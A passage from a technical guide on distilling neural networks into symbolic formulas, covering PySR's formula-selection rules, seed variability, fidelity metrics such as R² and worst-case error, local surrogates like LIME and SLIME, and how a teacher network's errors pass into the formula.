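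Finally, the user chooses the inputs at which to sample the teacher. The teacher can label any number of inputs, but according to the workflow tips, about 1,000 are usually enough. Because the search minimises the average squared error over the sample, it mainly fits whatever makes the outputs vary most in that sample. In Behmer and colleagues' data, most of the variation came from the length scale and the resolution of the simulations. In short runs of 20 iterations, 6 of the 11 formulas left out the parameter they were supposed to describe.

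### The rule for picking one formula

PySR can pick one formula from the front automatically. It first gives each candidate a score, which is the drop in log error per added unit of complexity:

score = ln(error of the previous candidate / error of this one) / (added complexity)

The previous candidate is the next simpler one on the front. The simplest candidate has nothing to compare with and scores zero. Here is the calculation for a made-up front of four formulas:

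| Complexity | Error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | ln(0.50/0.05)/2 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 0.04 | ln(0.05/0.04)/4 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.004 | ln(0.04/0.004)/6 | 0.38 |

The formula of complexity 5 has the highest score, although the formula of complexity 15 has only 8% of its error. Each cuts the previous formula's error by a factor of ten, but the formula of complexity 5 does so with two extra nodes instead of six.

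PySR's reference page lists three settings for selecting a formula. The setting "score" picks the formula with the highest score, "accuracy" picks the one with the lowest error, and the default, "best", picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. Here the lowest error is 0.004, so the cutoff is 1.5 × 0.004 = 0.006, and only the formula of complexity 15 meets it. The default therefore picks that formula, while "score" picks the one of complexity 5.

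Papers don't always distinguish the two settings. Tan and colleagues give the score formula as PySR's way of choosing and do not mention the cutoff. In *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, Fall (2026) ran PySR on 50 noisy points from a quadratic curve, without a teacher network. The paper reports that PySR's "default" picked an exponential with an error of 0.0102, although the front also contained a formula with an error of 0.00139. Within the range of the data, the exponential had an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the other formula, and it did far worse outside that range. But the exponential's error was about seven times the lowest, and the documented default only accepts errors up to 1.5 times the lowest, so the pick must have come from the "score" setting or something like it. The example shows a risk of using the score without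 the cutoff, but it doesn't show that the documented default has the same fault.

The default has a different weakness in distillation. With noisy measurements, even the true formula has some error, and longer formulas can't improve on it much without fitting noise. The true formula is therefore likely to fall within the cutoff of 1.5 times the lowest error. A teacher's outputs contain no random noise, so a longer formula can keep reducing the error by copying ever smaller quirks of the network. A short formula that is close enough for any practical purpose can then miss the cutoff. This may be why PySR chose something longer than the correct equation for three of the four arithmetic tasks that Tan and colleagues gave a language model, even though the correct equation was on the front.

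Criteria from statistics run into the same problem. One of them, minimum description length, picks the formula that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its errors. In the version that Fall uses, the quantity to minimise is

(n/2) ln(error) + (complexity) ln(k) + (number of constants / 2) ln(n)

where n is the number of data points and k is the number of available symbols. With 1,000 points and 11 symbols, going from complexity 5 to 15 on the made-up front lowers the first term by 1,263 and raises the second by only 24. Each extra constant adds about 3.5. Sampling the teacher at 10,000 points would lower the first term ten times as much. The criterion treats every point as new evidence, but a researcher can draw as many points from a teacher as they like, so the penalty on length loses its force.

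It is more sensible to set the required fidelity beforehand and then take the simplest formula that meets it. If the teacher's outputs have a variance of 1, the four formulas have fidelities of 0.50, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.996. The simplest formula that reaches 0.95 has complexity 5, and the simplest that reaches 0.99 has complexity 15.

Behmer and colleagues wrote their own selection rule. They first removed formulas that ignored the parameter, had zero slope, or contained a constant larger than 100 in absolute value, then took the simplest remaining formula with an error within 10% of the lowest. For 8 of the 11 parameters, this gave a different formula from the one with the lowest error. One of the lowest-error formulas contained the constants 1601.11 and −1598.32, which is usually a sign that two large terms nearly cancel.

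### Refitting the constants

After choosing a formula, a researcher may refit its constants, usually to the original data. PySR supports this by exporting formulas to PyTorch and JAX, two libraries for training networks, with the constants as trainable parameters. Refitting can correct some of the teacher's errors, but the refitted formula is no longer a pure copy of the teacher.

The five points in the first section show the effect. The teacher's outputs were 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and the data were 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6. The straight line closest to the teacher is 0.8 + 1.6x, with a fidelity of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.80. Refitting its two constants to the data gives 1.6 + 1.2x, which raises accuracy to 0.90 but lowers fidelity to 0.92. Reporting the refitted line with the original fidelity would overstate how closely it matches the teacher, so researchers need to measure fidelity again after refitting.

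The refitted line is also identical to a straight line fitted to the data without a teacher. Refitting Eshbaugh's linear formula for insurance costs would likewise turn it into the direct baseline. Once all the constants come from the data, the teacher has contributed only the formula's form, so the fair direct baseline is a formula search run on the data.

Tan and colleagues also describe another adjustment for formulas that replace one component of a network. They keep the formula fixed and continue training the rest of the network, which can compensate for the formula's errors. This may improve the predictions, but it changes the network around the formula, so the original teacher's accuracy no longer describes the combined model.

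### How much accuracy a short formula costs

Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026), in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, tracked the error from a network to a one-line formula. In their hardest task, a graph network predicted how strongly molecules bind to metal surfaces, using 1,679 examples. They fitted expressions to each component of the network with SISSO, which builds a large library of candidate terms and selects a few, whereas PySR evolves formulas. They then recombined the expressions and refitted all the coefficients to the binding energies. They also added linear corrections because the expressions alone did not match the network closely enough.

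They then compressed the model into a sum of a few *motifs*, each combining properties of neighbouring atoms in a fixed way. For comparison, they ran SISSO on averaged properties of the atoms and bonds, without a network.

| Model | Size | Typical error (eV) | Examples scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | not given as a formula | 0.19 | Held out in turn |
| Distilled, all corrections | 1,912 terms | 0.23 | Test set |
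| Distilled, fewer corrections | 801 terms | 0.27 | Test set |
| Distilled, fewer corrections | 801 terms | 0.21 | All |
| Formula with 30 motifs | 30 motifs | about 0.47 | All |
| Short formula | 2 motifs | 0.66 | All |
| Direct search | 7 descriptors | about 0.57 | All |
| Direct search | 4 descriptors | 0.69 | All |

The errors are root mean squared errors, and only rows computed on the same examples are strictly comparable. "All" includes the examples used for fitting, which is probably why the 801-term model has an error of 0.21 there and 0.27 on the test set.

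Replacing the network's components with expressions reduced accuracy relatively little, but the resulting formula had 801 terms, too many for anyone to read. Cutting it to two motifs raised the error from 0.21 to 0.66, about a tenfold increase in squared error. At that length, its error was only 0.03 eV lower than the direct search's. The short formula had the smaller error in 56 of the 88 cases where a molecule was attached to the surface at three or more points, and in 231 of the 471, or about half, where it was attached at two.

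Yao and colleagues describe a trade-off between complexity and "predictive fidelity", but they calculate these errors against the binding energies, so the errors measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the network. The paper's physical interpretations rest mainly on the short formulas, so the relevant error for interpretation is 0.66, not the teacher's 0.19.

### Why repeated runs give different formulas

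PySR starts from random expressions, changes them at random, and tests only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. According to PySR's workflow tips, a search can appear to settle and then find a new family of expressions, so stopping later can also change the answer. Reusing a random seed is not enough to get the same result, because the populations run in parallel and finish at different times, which changes which expressions migrate between them. To repeat a run exactly, the user also has to turn on the deterministic setting and turn off parallel processing. Another seed might still give a different formula.

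Several forms often fit the sample about equally well. Between −0.5 and 0.5, sin(x) and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003, so small random differences in the search can determine which one is kept. A formula's score can also vary between runs because it depends on the neighbouring formulas. If a second run found the same formulas as the made-up front, plus one of complexity 4 with an error of 0.06, the new formula would score 2.12. The score of the unchanged formula of complexity 5 would drop from 1.15 to 0.18.

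The same procedure can produce quite different errors when only the random seed changes. *Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions* (2026) reports 20 runs, each with a different seed, of a procedure that trains a network to represent a probability distribution and then applies PySR to it. The mean squared error was between 0.01 and 0.10 in seven runs, between 0.10 and 0.15 in eight, and above 0.15 in five. Some of that spread may come from training the network rather than from the formula search.

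Behmer and colleagues ran the formula search with five seeds on the same teacher. For a parameter that describes the quasars' spectra, the formula from their main run had a typical slope error of 13% relative to the teacher. Across the five seeds, this error ranged from 11% to 65%, with a median of 52%, so the main run alone would have made the slope look more reliable than it was.

Running several seeds usually takes little time. A standard search in that study took a median of 4.2 minutes on four processor cores, so five seeds would take about 21 minutes. A paper should report the whole front from each seed, including every candidate's expression, complexity and error. It should also report the operators, the complexity limit and the selection rule. Cranmer also used whole fronts when comparing symbolic regression programs, reasoning that the choice of selection rule is somewhat arbitrary.

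Before counting how many seeds agree, a researcher should simplify the formulas algebraically, since the same function can be written in different ways. If the simplified forms still differ but their values match on new inputs, any of them can stand in for the teacher on inputs of that kind. To make a claim about the form itself, such as that the relationship contains a sine, the researcher needs the sine to appear in most runs.

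## Measuring how closely the formula follows the teacher

A search program prints an error beside each formula, but it calculates that error on the inputs it used to find the formula. A proper fidelity score needs fresh inputs. The teacher can label these at almost no cost, so there is no excuse for reporting fidelity on the fitting sample alone. The measurement takes four steps:

1. Draw new inputs from the distribution that the formula will meet in use.
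2. Run the teacher on them. Its outputs are the target, and the measured data play no part.
3. Run the formula on the same inputs, and count any for which it returns no finite number.
4. Calculate R², a typical error and the worst errors.

Suppose the teacher computes x + sin(πx), and the researcher samples it at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Because sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, the formula S(x) = x matches all four outputs and has a fidelity of 1. On new inputs spread evenly between 0 and 3, the mean squared error is 0.5 and the teacher's variance is 1.205, so fidelity is 0.59.

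*SAILS* (2026) explains a trained model by fitting smooth curves to the effects of its inputs. It reports R² values of 0.999 and above on the fitting sample, but acknowledges that such scores show only that the curves are flexible enough and cannot detect overfitting. In each repetition, 10,000 extra inputs were also drawn, but they were used only to test the original models.

Testing on more fresh inputs can reveal rarer failures. If a formula fails on 1 input in 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no failures, while a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain some. With 10,000 inputs, a researcher can also be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of inputs have an error larger than the largest in the sample. A researcher who uses fresh inputs to choose between candidate formulas should score the winner on another fresh set, because the lowest of several errors is partly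 due to luck.

R² has no units, so it does not give the size of the error. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore recommends reading it alongside the root-mean-square error and the mean absolute error, which are both averages. *Reduced-Order Surrogates for Forced Flexible Mesh Coastal-Ocean Models* (2026), which describes a fast substitute for a simulation of coastal waters, also gives the median and the 1st and 99th percentiles of the error to show how widely the error varies over space and time.

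The count of missing values matters because a formula containing log(x − 0.1) has no real value when x is below 0.1. Silently dropping those inputs would make the formula look better than it is. *Geometry-Aware Smoothing Selection for Noisy Scattered Surface Reconstruction* (2026), a comparison of ways to reconstruct a surface from scattered measurements, tracks such failures separately. It also compares the methods only on points where all of them returned a number, so that no method gains by failing on the hardest points.

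### The same error can give very different scores

The variance in the denominator of R² depends on which inputs the researcher samples. Take the teacher T(x) = x and a formula with a root-mean-square error of 0.1, on inputs spread evenly over three different ranges:

| Range of x | Variance of the teacher | Root-mean-square error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.1 | −2 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
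| −10 to 10 | 33.3 | 0.1 | 0.9997 |

The formula is equally far from the teacher in every row. A researcher can therefore raise a fidelity score just by sampling the teacher more widely, as long as the error doesn't grow as fast as the range. Two papers might report fidelities of 0.97 and 0.9997 for equally good formulas, and readers could tell only by comparing the errors in the output's own units.

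### Large errors on a few inputs

Two formulas for the same teacher could have different patterns of error. Formula A might be off by 0.1 standard deviations of the teacher's outputs on every input, while formula B is exact on 99% of inputs and off by one standard deviation on the other 1%.

| | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.1 | 0.01 |
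| Median error | 0.1 | 0 |
| 95th percentile of error | 0.1 | 0 |
| Largest error | 0.1 | 1 |

The mean squared error is 0.01 in both cases, since 1% of 1² equals 0.1². R² and the root-mean-square error are therefore also the same for both formulas. B's median and 95th percentile errors are zero, which makes it look perfect, and only its largest error shows that it sometimes fails badly. Formula B might be better for estimating an average over many cases, but it would be a bad choice if the 1% were a group of patients.

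Random sampling is a slow way to find the largest error. A researcher can start from the worst inputs in the sample and use the gradients of T and S to adjust them step by step, widening the gap between T(x) and S(x). The search should stay among inputs that could really occur, or it may find a huge error that never arises in practice.

### Slopes

A formula can have a high R² on the values and still have wrong slopes like those that Behmer and colleagues found. Suppose the teacher has learned T(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) on the range from −1 to 1, and the formula is S(x) = x. The gap between them never exceeds 0.01, and R² on the values is 0.99985. But the teacher's slope is 1 + 10cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11, while the formula's slope is always 1. R² calculated on the slopes is about 0.

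This matters when someone uses slopes to say how the teacher responds to a small change in an input, or to search for the input that gives the highest output. It makes no difference to someone who only needs the values, and the ripple may well be a flaw in the teacher.

*Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) addresses a similar problem in training one network to copy another. Many different students can agree with the teacher at a limited number of points, so the paper adds the difference in slopes to the training loss. It also shows that fitting the student to the teacher at slightly perturbed inputs has much the same effect. If D is the gap between teacher and student at x, and D′ is its slope, then the gap at x + ξ is about D + ξD′. Averaging its square over random perturbations ξ with variance s² gives D² + s²D′², so a mismatch in slope increases the loss.

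Comparing the slopes directly would reveal the ripple, but perturbing the inputs would not. With perturbations of standard deviation 0.0001, the second term adds only about 1% to the average squared error, and with larger perturbations the gap still never exceeds 0.01.

### Rates of change and whole trajectories

If a formula predicts how fast a system is changing, its errors add up over time. A small error that always has the same sign can do more harm than a larger one that keeps switching sign. Suppose one formula always overestimates a speed by 0.01, and another is off by 0.05 sin(10t), where t is the time in seconds. The second has 12.5 times the mean squared error in speed. But after 10 seconds, the first formula's position is off by 0.1, while the second's has never been off by more than 0.01.

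This may be what happened in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, where the formula of complexity 30 had the lowest error on rates of change but a formula of complexity 23 did better on whole trajectories. The system was a magnet floating above a coil, with a neural network controlling the current. The teacher was a second, smaller network trained to predict the magnet's motion. The researchers sampled rates of change from this teacher, searched for formulas that fit them, and then simulated each candidate over the full length of the recordings. After discarding candidates that ignored the control signal or became unstable, they kept the one with the lowest trajectory error.

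The two scores used different targets, however. The researchers compared the formulas' rates of change with the teacher's, but they compared the simulated trajectories with recordings of the system itself. The simpler formula may have scored better partly because its departures from the teacher happened to cancel some of the teacher's errors. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to simulate the teacher from the same starting points and compare the formulas' trajectories with the teacher's as well.

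### Choosing an input with the formula

When a formula is used to pick the best of many options, such as which material to make or which control signal is most likely to cause a failure, it only has to rank a good option first. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, proved that a high R² is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. Their theorem compares a fast model's predictions with the true value of each option, but the proof is purely algebraic, so it also holds when the teacher's outputs replace the true values.

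A formula can have a high R² and still pick a worthless option as the best. Suppose there are 1,000 options, half worth 1 and half worth 0. The formula gives the exact value of every option except one of the worthless ones, which it rates at 1.1. The total squared error is 1.1² = 1.21, and the squared deviations of the values from their mean add up to 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, so R² is 1 − 1.21/250 = 0.995. But the formula ranks the worthless option it overrates first. With 100,000 options split the same way, the same mistake leaves R² at 0.99995.

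A formula can pick the better option without a high R². For example, if two options are worth 0 and 1 and the formula rates them at 0 and 3, it still picks the better one. The total squared error is 4 and the total squared deviation from the mean is 0.5, so R² is 1 − 4/0.5 = −7.

Ma and Zhao also show that a formula's pick from any set of options is always within ε of the best one if and only if the formula never reverses the order of two options whose values differ by more than ε. A formula can rank options poorly even when its R² is fairly high. In the insurance study by Henckaerts and colleagues, a small decision tree copied the complex model's predictions on one portfolio with an R² of 0.88, but the average of its linear and rank correlations with those predictions was only 0.75. A linear correlation can't be lower than the square root of R², which is 0.94 here, so the rank correlation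 must have been below 0.6. The tree had at most 16 final branches and gave every customer in a branch the same prediction, so it could not rank customers within a branch.

Picking the option the formula rates highest also tends to pick one that it overestimates. Suppose the errors are random and normally distributed with an average of zero. Ma and Zhao's bounds imply that the formula overestimates the highest-rated of 1,000 options by at most 3.7 standard deviations on average, and by at least 1.9 if all the options are actually equally good. The typical error on random inputs would therefore greatly understate the error on the chosen option. A search for conditions that make a system fail has the same problem, which is a good reason to test each supposed failure on the real system, as the researchers did with the floating magnet.

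Ma and Zhao tested 432 fitted models on three tasks for which they knew the value of every option. For each model they measured *regret*, the value lost by taking the model's choice instead of the best option. In the two tasks of choosing settings for a learning algorithm, the rank correlation between R² and regret was between 0.59 and 0.80. In the third task, choosing among 15,625 network designs, it was only 0.38 for models trained on typical designs and 0.33 for models trained on the worse half.

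An alternative test did much better. The model chooses from a random set of options, another option is drawn at random, and the test checks whether the new option is clearly better than the chosen one. How often it was had a rank correlation with regret of 0.89 to 0.99, or 0.80 to 0.94 with only 120 repetitions. Ma and Zhao point out that this result is partly expected, because the test imitates the task on which regret is measured.

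They designed the test for options that are slow to evaluate. In distillation the teacher is usually fast, so instead of relying on R², a researcher can run the teacher on every option in a set and calculate how much worse the formula's choice scores than the best one.

### Whether close copies expose a model's flaws

One reason to copy a model in a simpler form is to find out what is wrong with it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this by planting flaws on purpose. Using data on stroke patients, they trained four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models, with one flaw per copy. The flaws were of three kinds:

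- The copy underestimated the risk for a particular group, such as women with a severe type of stroke.
- It reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk.
- It added a sudden jump or drop in risk at an arbitrary point, such as above the age of 69.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could send made-up patient data to a model and read the predictions, but it could not see inside the model and did not know that anybody had planted flaws. In each run it had to write a simple substitute for the model and list the model's problems. A program judged its answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first run.

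The substitutes were sums of straight-line pieces and products of inputs. Their mean R² against the audited models was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler substitute that Liu and Yang fitted themselves. Both scores used patients that played no part in training the audited models, and the target was each model's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted risk p. The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the closeness of the copy did not predict whether it would:

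| Kind of model | Mean R² of the substitute | Mean absolute difference (log-odds) | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.010 | 15 of 18 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.085 | 18 of 18 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.141 | 18 of 18 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.269 | 18 of 18 |

All three misses concerned the same flaw, in the kind of model that the auditor copied most closely. Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty with perceiving where things are, in a logistic regression. The reversal changed the predictions for 18% of patients, by an average of 0.58. If all three substitutes had kept the original effect, they would have differed from the model by about 0.18 × 0.58 = 0.10 on average. But the differences for all eight logistic regressions averaged 0.010, so they added up to only about 0.08.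 At least one substitute therefore almost certainly contained the reversed effect, yet the auditor did not list it as a problem. One missed flaw, which was also the smallest of the planted reversals, is too little evidence to conclude that close copies make flaws harder to find.

A copy can also have a high R² without reproducing the model's flaw. Some of the planted flaws shifted the log-odds by 1 for about 6% of patients. If a model's log-odds had a variance of 2, a copy that ignored such a flaw but was otherwise exact would still have an R² of about 0.97.

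The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those described a real feature of the model that was smaller than the threshold, typically a small step in a tree-based model. About 15% of the checkable reports had no basis that Liu and Yang could find. The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, which would help a human reader. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, although it had the advantage of a list of known risk factors.

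The study is good evidence that querying a model can reveal large flaws. It doesn't test whether someone could find them by reading the substitute, which had a median of 128 terms. The auditor's instructions described the three kinds of problem to look for, so the result may not extend to other kinds of flaws.

### Fidelity around a single input

When no short formula fits the teacher everywhere, a researcher can fit one around a single input. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which perturbs an input, records how the model's predictions change, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to nearby points. Fong and Motani's SLIME, from 2025, uses symbolic regression instead. Tan and colleagues built it into SymTorch. For an input x*, their version minimises

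Σ π(z)(T(z) − S(z))² over synthetic points z + M · Σ (T(z) − S(z))² over real neighbours z

where π(z) = exp(−‖z − x*‖²/σ²). The synthetic points are random perturbations of x*, the weight π shrinks with distance, and M determines how much the real data points count. The number of neighbours also controls the size of the region, because the program uses their spread to decide how far to perturb x*.

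Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight datasets, at five inputs in each. They trained a network on each dataset, fitted both kinds of local model, and scored them against the network on 500 fresh points from the region. For the two datasets with numerical outputs, they report a weighted R², in which nearby points count more. Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores were:

| Dataset | LIME | SLIME |
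|---|---|---|
| California Housing | −74.08, −39.59, −31.57, −30.12, −6.64 | −0.18, −0.17, −0.07, 0.21, 0.81 |
| Concrete | −54.81, −22.94, −13.86, −9.38, 0.69 | −0.74, 0.21, 0.22, 0.62, 0.81 |

SLIME did better at all ten inputs. But at four of them its score was below zero, so a constant equal to the local average would have matched the network better than the formula did. The errors were not large. At the Concrete input with a score of −0.74, the mean squared error was 0.06, which would give an R² of 0.94 over the whole dataset, whose variance is scaled to 1. The score is low because the network's output hardly varies in such a small region, as in the first row of the table for T(x) = x.

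LIME's scores are too low to be explained mainly by its use of a linear model. A linear model fitted to the 500 synthetic points would have done at least as well on those points as predicting the local average, and with only eight inputs it should do nearly as well on new ones. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which fit it to a much wider region, and then tested it in the small region used to fit SLIME. The difference in scores therefore reflects the choice of region more than the difference between linear models and formulas. A linear model fitted to SLIME's points would be a fairer baseline.

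In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu compared LIME with two methods that draw their points directly from the region of interest. One was LEMON, which fits a linear model as LIME does, and the other was their own method, which fits a model made of straight-line pieces. They scored all three on 50,000 fresh points per input. Averaged over their tests, LEMON had 47% less error than LIME and their own method had 65% less, so most of the improvement came from sampling directly from the region of interest, and a smaller part from replacing the linear model.

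They also found that the error depends heavily on the region's width. For a neural network trained on a wine dataset, their method's root-mean-square error in predicted probability was 0.008 at a width of 0.1, 0.106 at a width of 1, and 0.202 at LIME's default width, which is ¾√n for n inputs, or 2.7 for the 13 inputs here. They consider that default too wide to count as local. But a low error is easy to achieve in a narrow region, because any smooth model is nearly constant there. The error tends to overstate how well a local formula fits and R² tends to understate it, so a researcher should report both.

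On the six classification datasets, Tan and colleagues' main score compares the predicted probabilities only at x*. SLIME scored better at 27 of the 30 inputs, LIME at one, and they tied at two. Agreement at one point is weak evidence of agreement in the region around it. For one person in an income dataset, SLIME was closer to the network at x*, with a divergence of 0.04 compared with LIME's 0.38. But SLIME was less accurate over the surrounding region, where its mean squared error in probability was 0.98 and LIME's was 0.70.

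### What to include in a fidelity report

- The part of the network that served as the teacher, and the exact output that the score uses, such as a probability, its log-odds or a rate of change.
- The source and number of the inputs for fitting and for scoring, with confirmation that the scoring inputs played no part in finding or choosing the formula.
- R², together with the variance of the teacher's outputs on the scoring inputs.
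- The root-mean-square, median, 99th-percentile and largest errors in the output's own units, and the input that gave the largest error.
- The number of inputs for which the formula returned no finite value.
- A separate score for slopes, trajectories or choices, if anybody will use the formula for them.
- For a local formula, the size of the region, the weights, and the score of a linear model fitted to the same points.

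## How the teacher's errors pass into the formula

A formula can be wrong about the world because it departs from the teacher, because the teacher is wrong, or both. At any input, the two errors add up exactly:

S(x) − f(x) = [S(x) − T(x)] + [T(x) − f(x)]

The formula's error relative to the truth is the sum of its error relative to the teacher and the teacher's own error relative to the truth. Fidelity measures only the first of these, and the two can reinforce each other or cancel.

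### Adding the two errors

Squaring both sides and averaging over the inputs gives

E(S − f)² = E(S − T)² + E(T − f)² + 2E[(S − T)(T − f)]

where E stands for the average. The last term is positive if the formula tends to depart from the teacher in the direction in which the teacher is already wrong. It is negative if the formula tends to depart in the opposite direction.

The five points in the first section show both cases, with the data in place of the truth. The formula differed from the teacher by −1 at one end and +1 at the other, and the teacher differed from the data by the same amounts. Summed over the five points, the first term was 2, the second was 2 and the last was 4, for a total of 8. With the other set of measurements, the teacher's errors changed sign, so the last term became −4 and the total was 0.

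If only the two R² values are known, the last term is unknown but bounded, because root-mean-square errors obey the triangle inequality. If a is the root-mean-square difference between the formula and the teacher, and b is the difference between the teacher and the truth, measured the same way, then the formula's root-mean-square error relative to the truth is at least |a − b| and at most a + b.

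Suppose fidelity is 0.99, the teacher's R² against the truth is 0.90, and the teacher's outputs and the truth both have a variance of 1. Then the mean squared difference between the formula and the teacher is a² = 0.01, and the teacher's mean squared error is b² = 0.10, so a = 0.100 and b = 0.316. The formula's root-mean-square error is between b − a = 0.216 and b + a = 0.416. Squaring these gives 0.047 and 0.173, so the formula's R² against the truth is between 0.83 and 0.95. If the two errors are uncorrelated and average zero, their mean squares add up to 0.11, and R² is 0.89.

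Here are the same calculations for other scores:

| Fidelity | Teacher's R² against the truth | Formula's R², lowest | Formula's R², errors uncorrelated | Formula's R², highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A researcher can infer little about a formula's accuracy from a fidelity of 0.99 without also knowing the teacher's accuracy. If the teacher's outputs and the true values have different variances, the researcher has to convert both R² values to mean squared errors before combining them.

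### When the formula beats its teacher

The formula is closer to the truth than the teacher if the first and last terms of the sum add up to less than zero. Rearranged, the condition is

E[(S − T)(f − T)] > ½E(S − T)²

f − T is the correction the teacher needs, and S − T is the change the formula makes. The formula beats the teacher only if the change correlates strongly enough with the correction, given the change's size. If both average zero, their correlation must be greater than a/(2b), which is only 0.16 for a fidelity of 0.99 and a teacher's R² of 0.90. If a is more than twice b, no correlation is high enough, so with a teacher's R² of 0.90, a formula with a fidelity below 0.60 cannot beat its teacher.

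The table also shows a problem with choosing formulas by fidelity. With this teacher, the true formula would have a fidelity of only 0.90, because it differs from the teacher by exactly the teacher's error. A search that ranks candidates by fidelity would place any formula that scores 0.99 above it, even one with an R² of 0.83 against the truth.

Checking whether the formula has beaten its teacher does not require knowing the truth. On measurements that played no part in training or fitting, random noise adds the same amount on average to both models' squared errors, so it drops out of the difference:

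E(S − y)² − E(T − y)² = E(S − f)² − E(T − f)²

This doesn't work on the training data, because the teacher may have fitted some of the noise there.

### Errors that a short formula copies

The formula's form determines which of the teacher's errors it can reproduce. Suppose the true function is 2x, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. One teacher has learned 1.8x, and another has learned 2x + 0.2 sin(50x), which is right on average but has a ripple. A researcher fits a straight line to each.

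| | Teacher 1.8x | Teacher 2x + 0.2 sin(50x) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's R² against the truth | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| Fitted line | 1.8x | 1.99x |
| Fidelity of the line | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| The line's R² against the truth | 0.990 | 0.99997 |

The rippled teacher is slightly less accurate and its formula has lower fidelity, but that formula is almost exactly right. The formula 1.8x has perfect fidelity and an R² of 0.99 against the truth, yet its constant is 10% too low. If the constant were a physical quantity, such as the stiffness of a spring, the formula would give the wrong value despite both high scores.

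The ripple disappears only because a straight line cannot follow it. The expression 2x + 0.2 sin(50x) has ten nodes, so a search that allows sines and has a size limit of at least ten nodes could copy the ripple too. Each longer formula on the Pareto front has higher fidelity, but past some point the added terms describe the teacher's mistakes. Dhar and colleagues' slope penalties remove such ripples from the teacher, but if they also flatten real slopes, even a short formula will copy that error.

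Before distilling, a researcher can check for errors that the formula is likely to copy by running the formula search on the teacher's residuals, y − T(x), from held-out measurements. If the true law is 2x and the teacher has learned 1.8x, the search would find 0.2x. If a short formula fits the residuals, a short formula fitted to the teacher will probably inherit the error.

Averaging several teachers trained from different random starts reduces the errors that differ between them. Suppose each teacher has a mean squared error of 0.10, of which 0.04 comes from an error they all share and 0.06 from errors that are independent between teachers. Averaging ten teachers reduces the second part to 0.006, for a total of 0.046. Adding more teachers doesn't reduce the shared 0.04.

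Something similar can happen without deliberate averaging, according to research on *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's outputs and outperforms it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) analyses a setting where a large enough student comes close to the average of the possible teachers but stays some distance from the one that trained it. A short formula is a very small student, so the result does not apply to it directly, but the distinction between errors peculiar to one teacher and errors shared by all of them still applies.

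### A guarantee, and its conditions

The same line of research has a theorem about when a copy must be better than its source. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's gain in accuracy to its disagreement with the teacher. As *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) summarises it, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the student's error on the teacher's labels. In the notation used here,

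E(S − f)² ≤ E(T − f)² − E(S − T)²

For the rippled teacher, the right-hand side is 0.0201 − 0.0200, or almost nothing, and the line's error is indeed almost nothing.

The student S is the closest point to T among the functions the student can represent. If this set of functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and it also contains the true function f, then the angle at S between the directions to T and to f is at least a right angle. The side from T to f is therefore the longest side of the triangle formed by S, T and f, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality.

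Unlike linear functions, short formulas don't form a convex set. For example, x·x has three nodes and sin(x) has two, but their average, 0.5(x·x + sin(x)), has eight. With a limit of five nodes, the set contains both formulas but not their average. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a search over expressions. It can cover the constants in a form chosen in advance, such as a + bx + cx², provided the true function has that form.

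Two results suggest that the pattern holds more generally than the theorem proves. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes experiments in which the pattern held at least roughly without convexity. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the proof to other ways of measuring error, including the one commonly used for classification. But when the truth is outside the student's set, the student can lose more accuracy than it gains. For example, if an accurate teacher has learned a curved relationship, fitting a straight line to its outputs removes the curve along with the teacher's errors.

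### The claim that a copy is always worse

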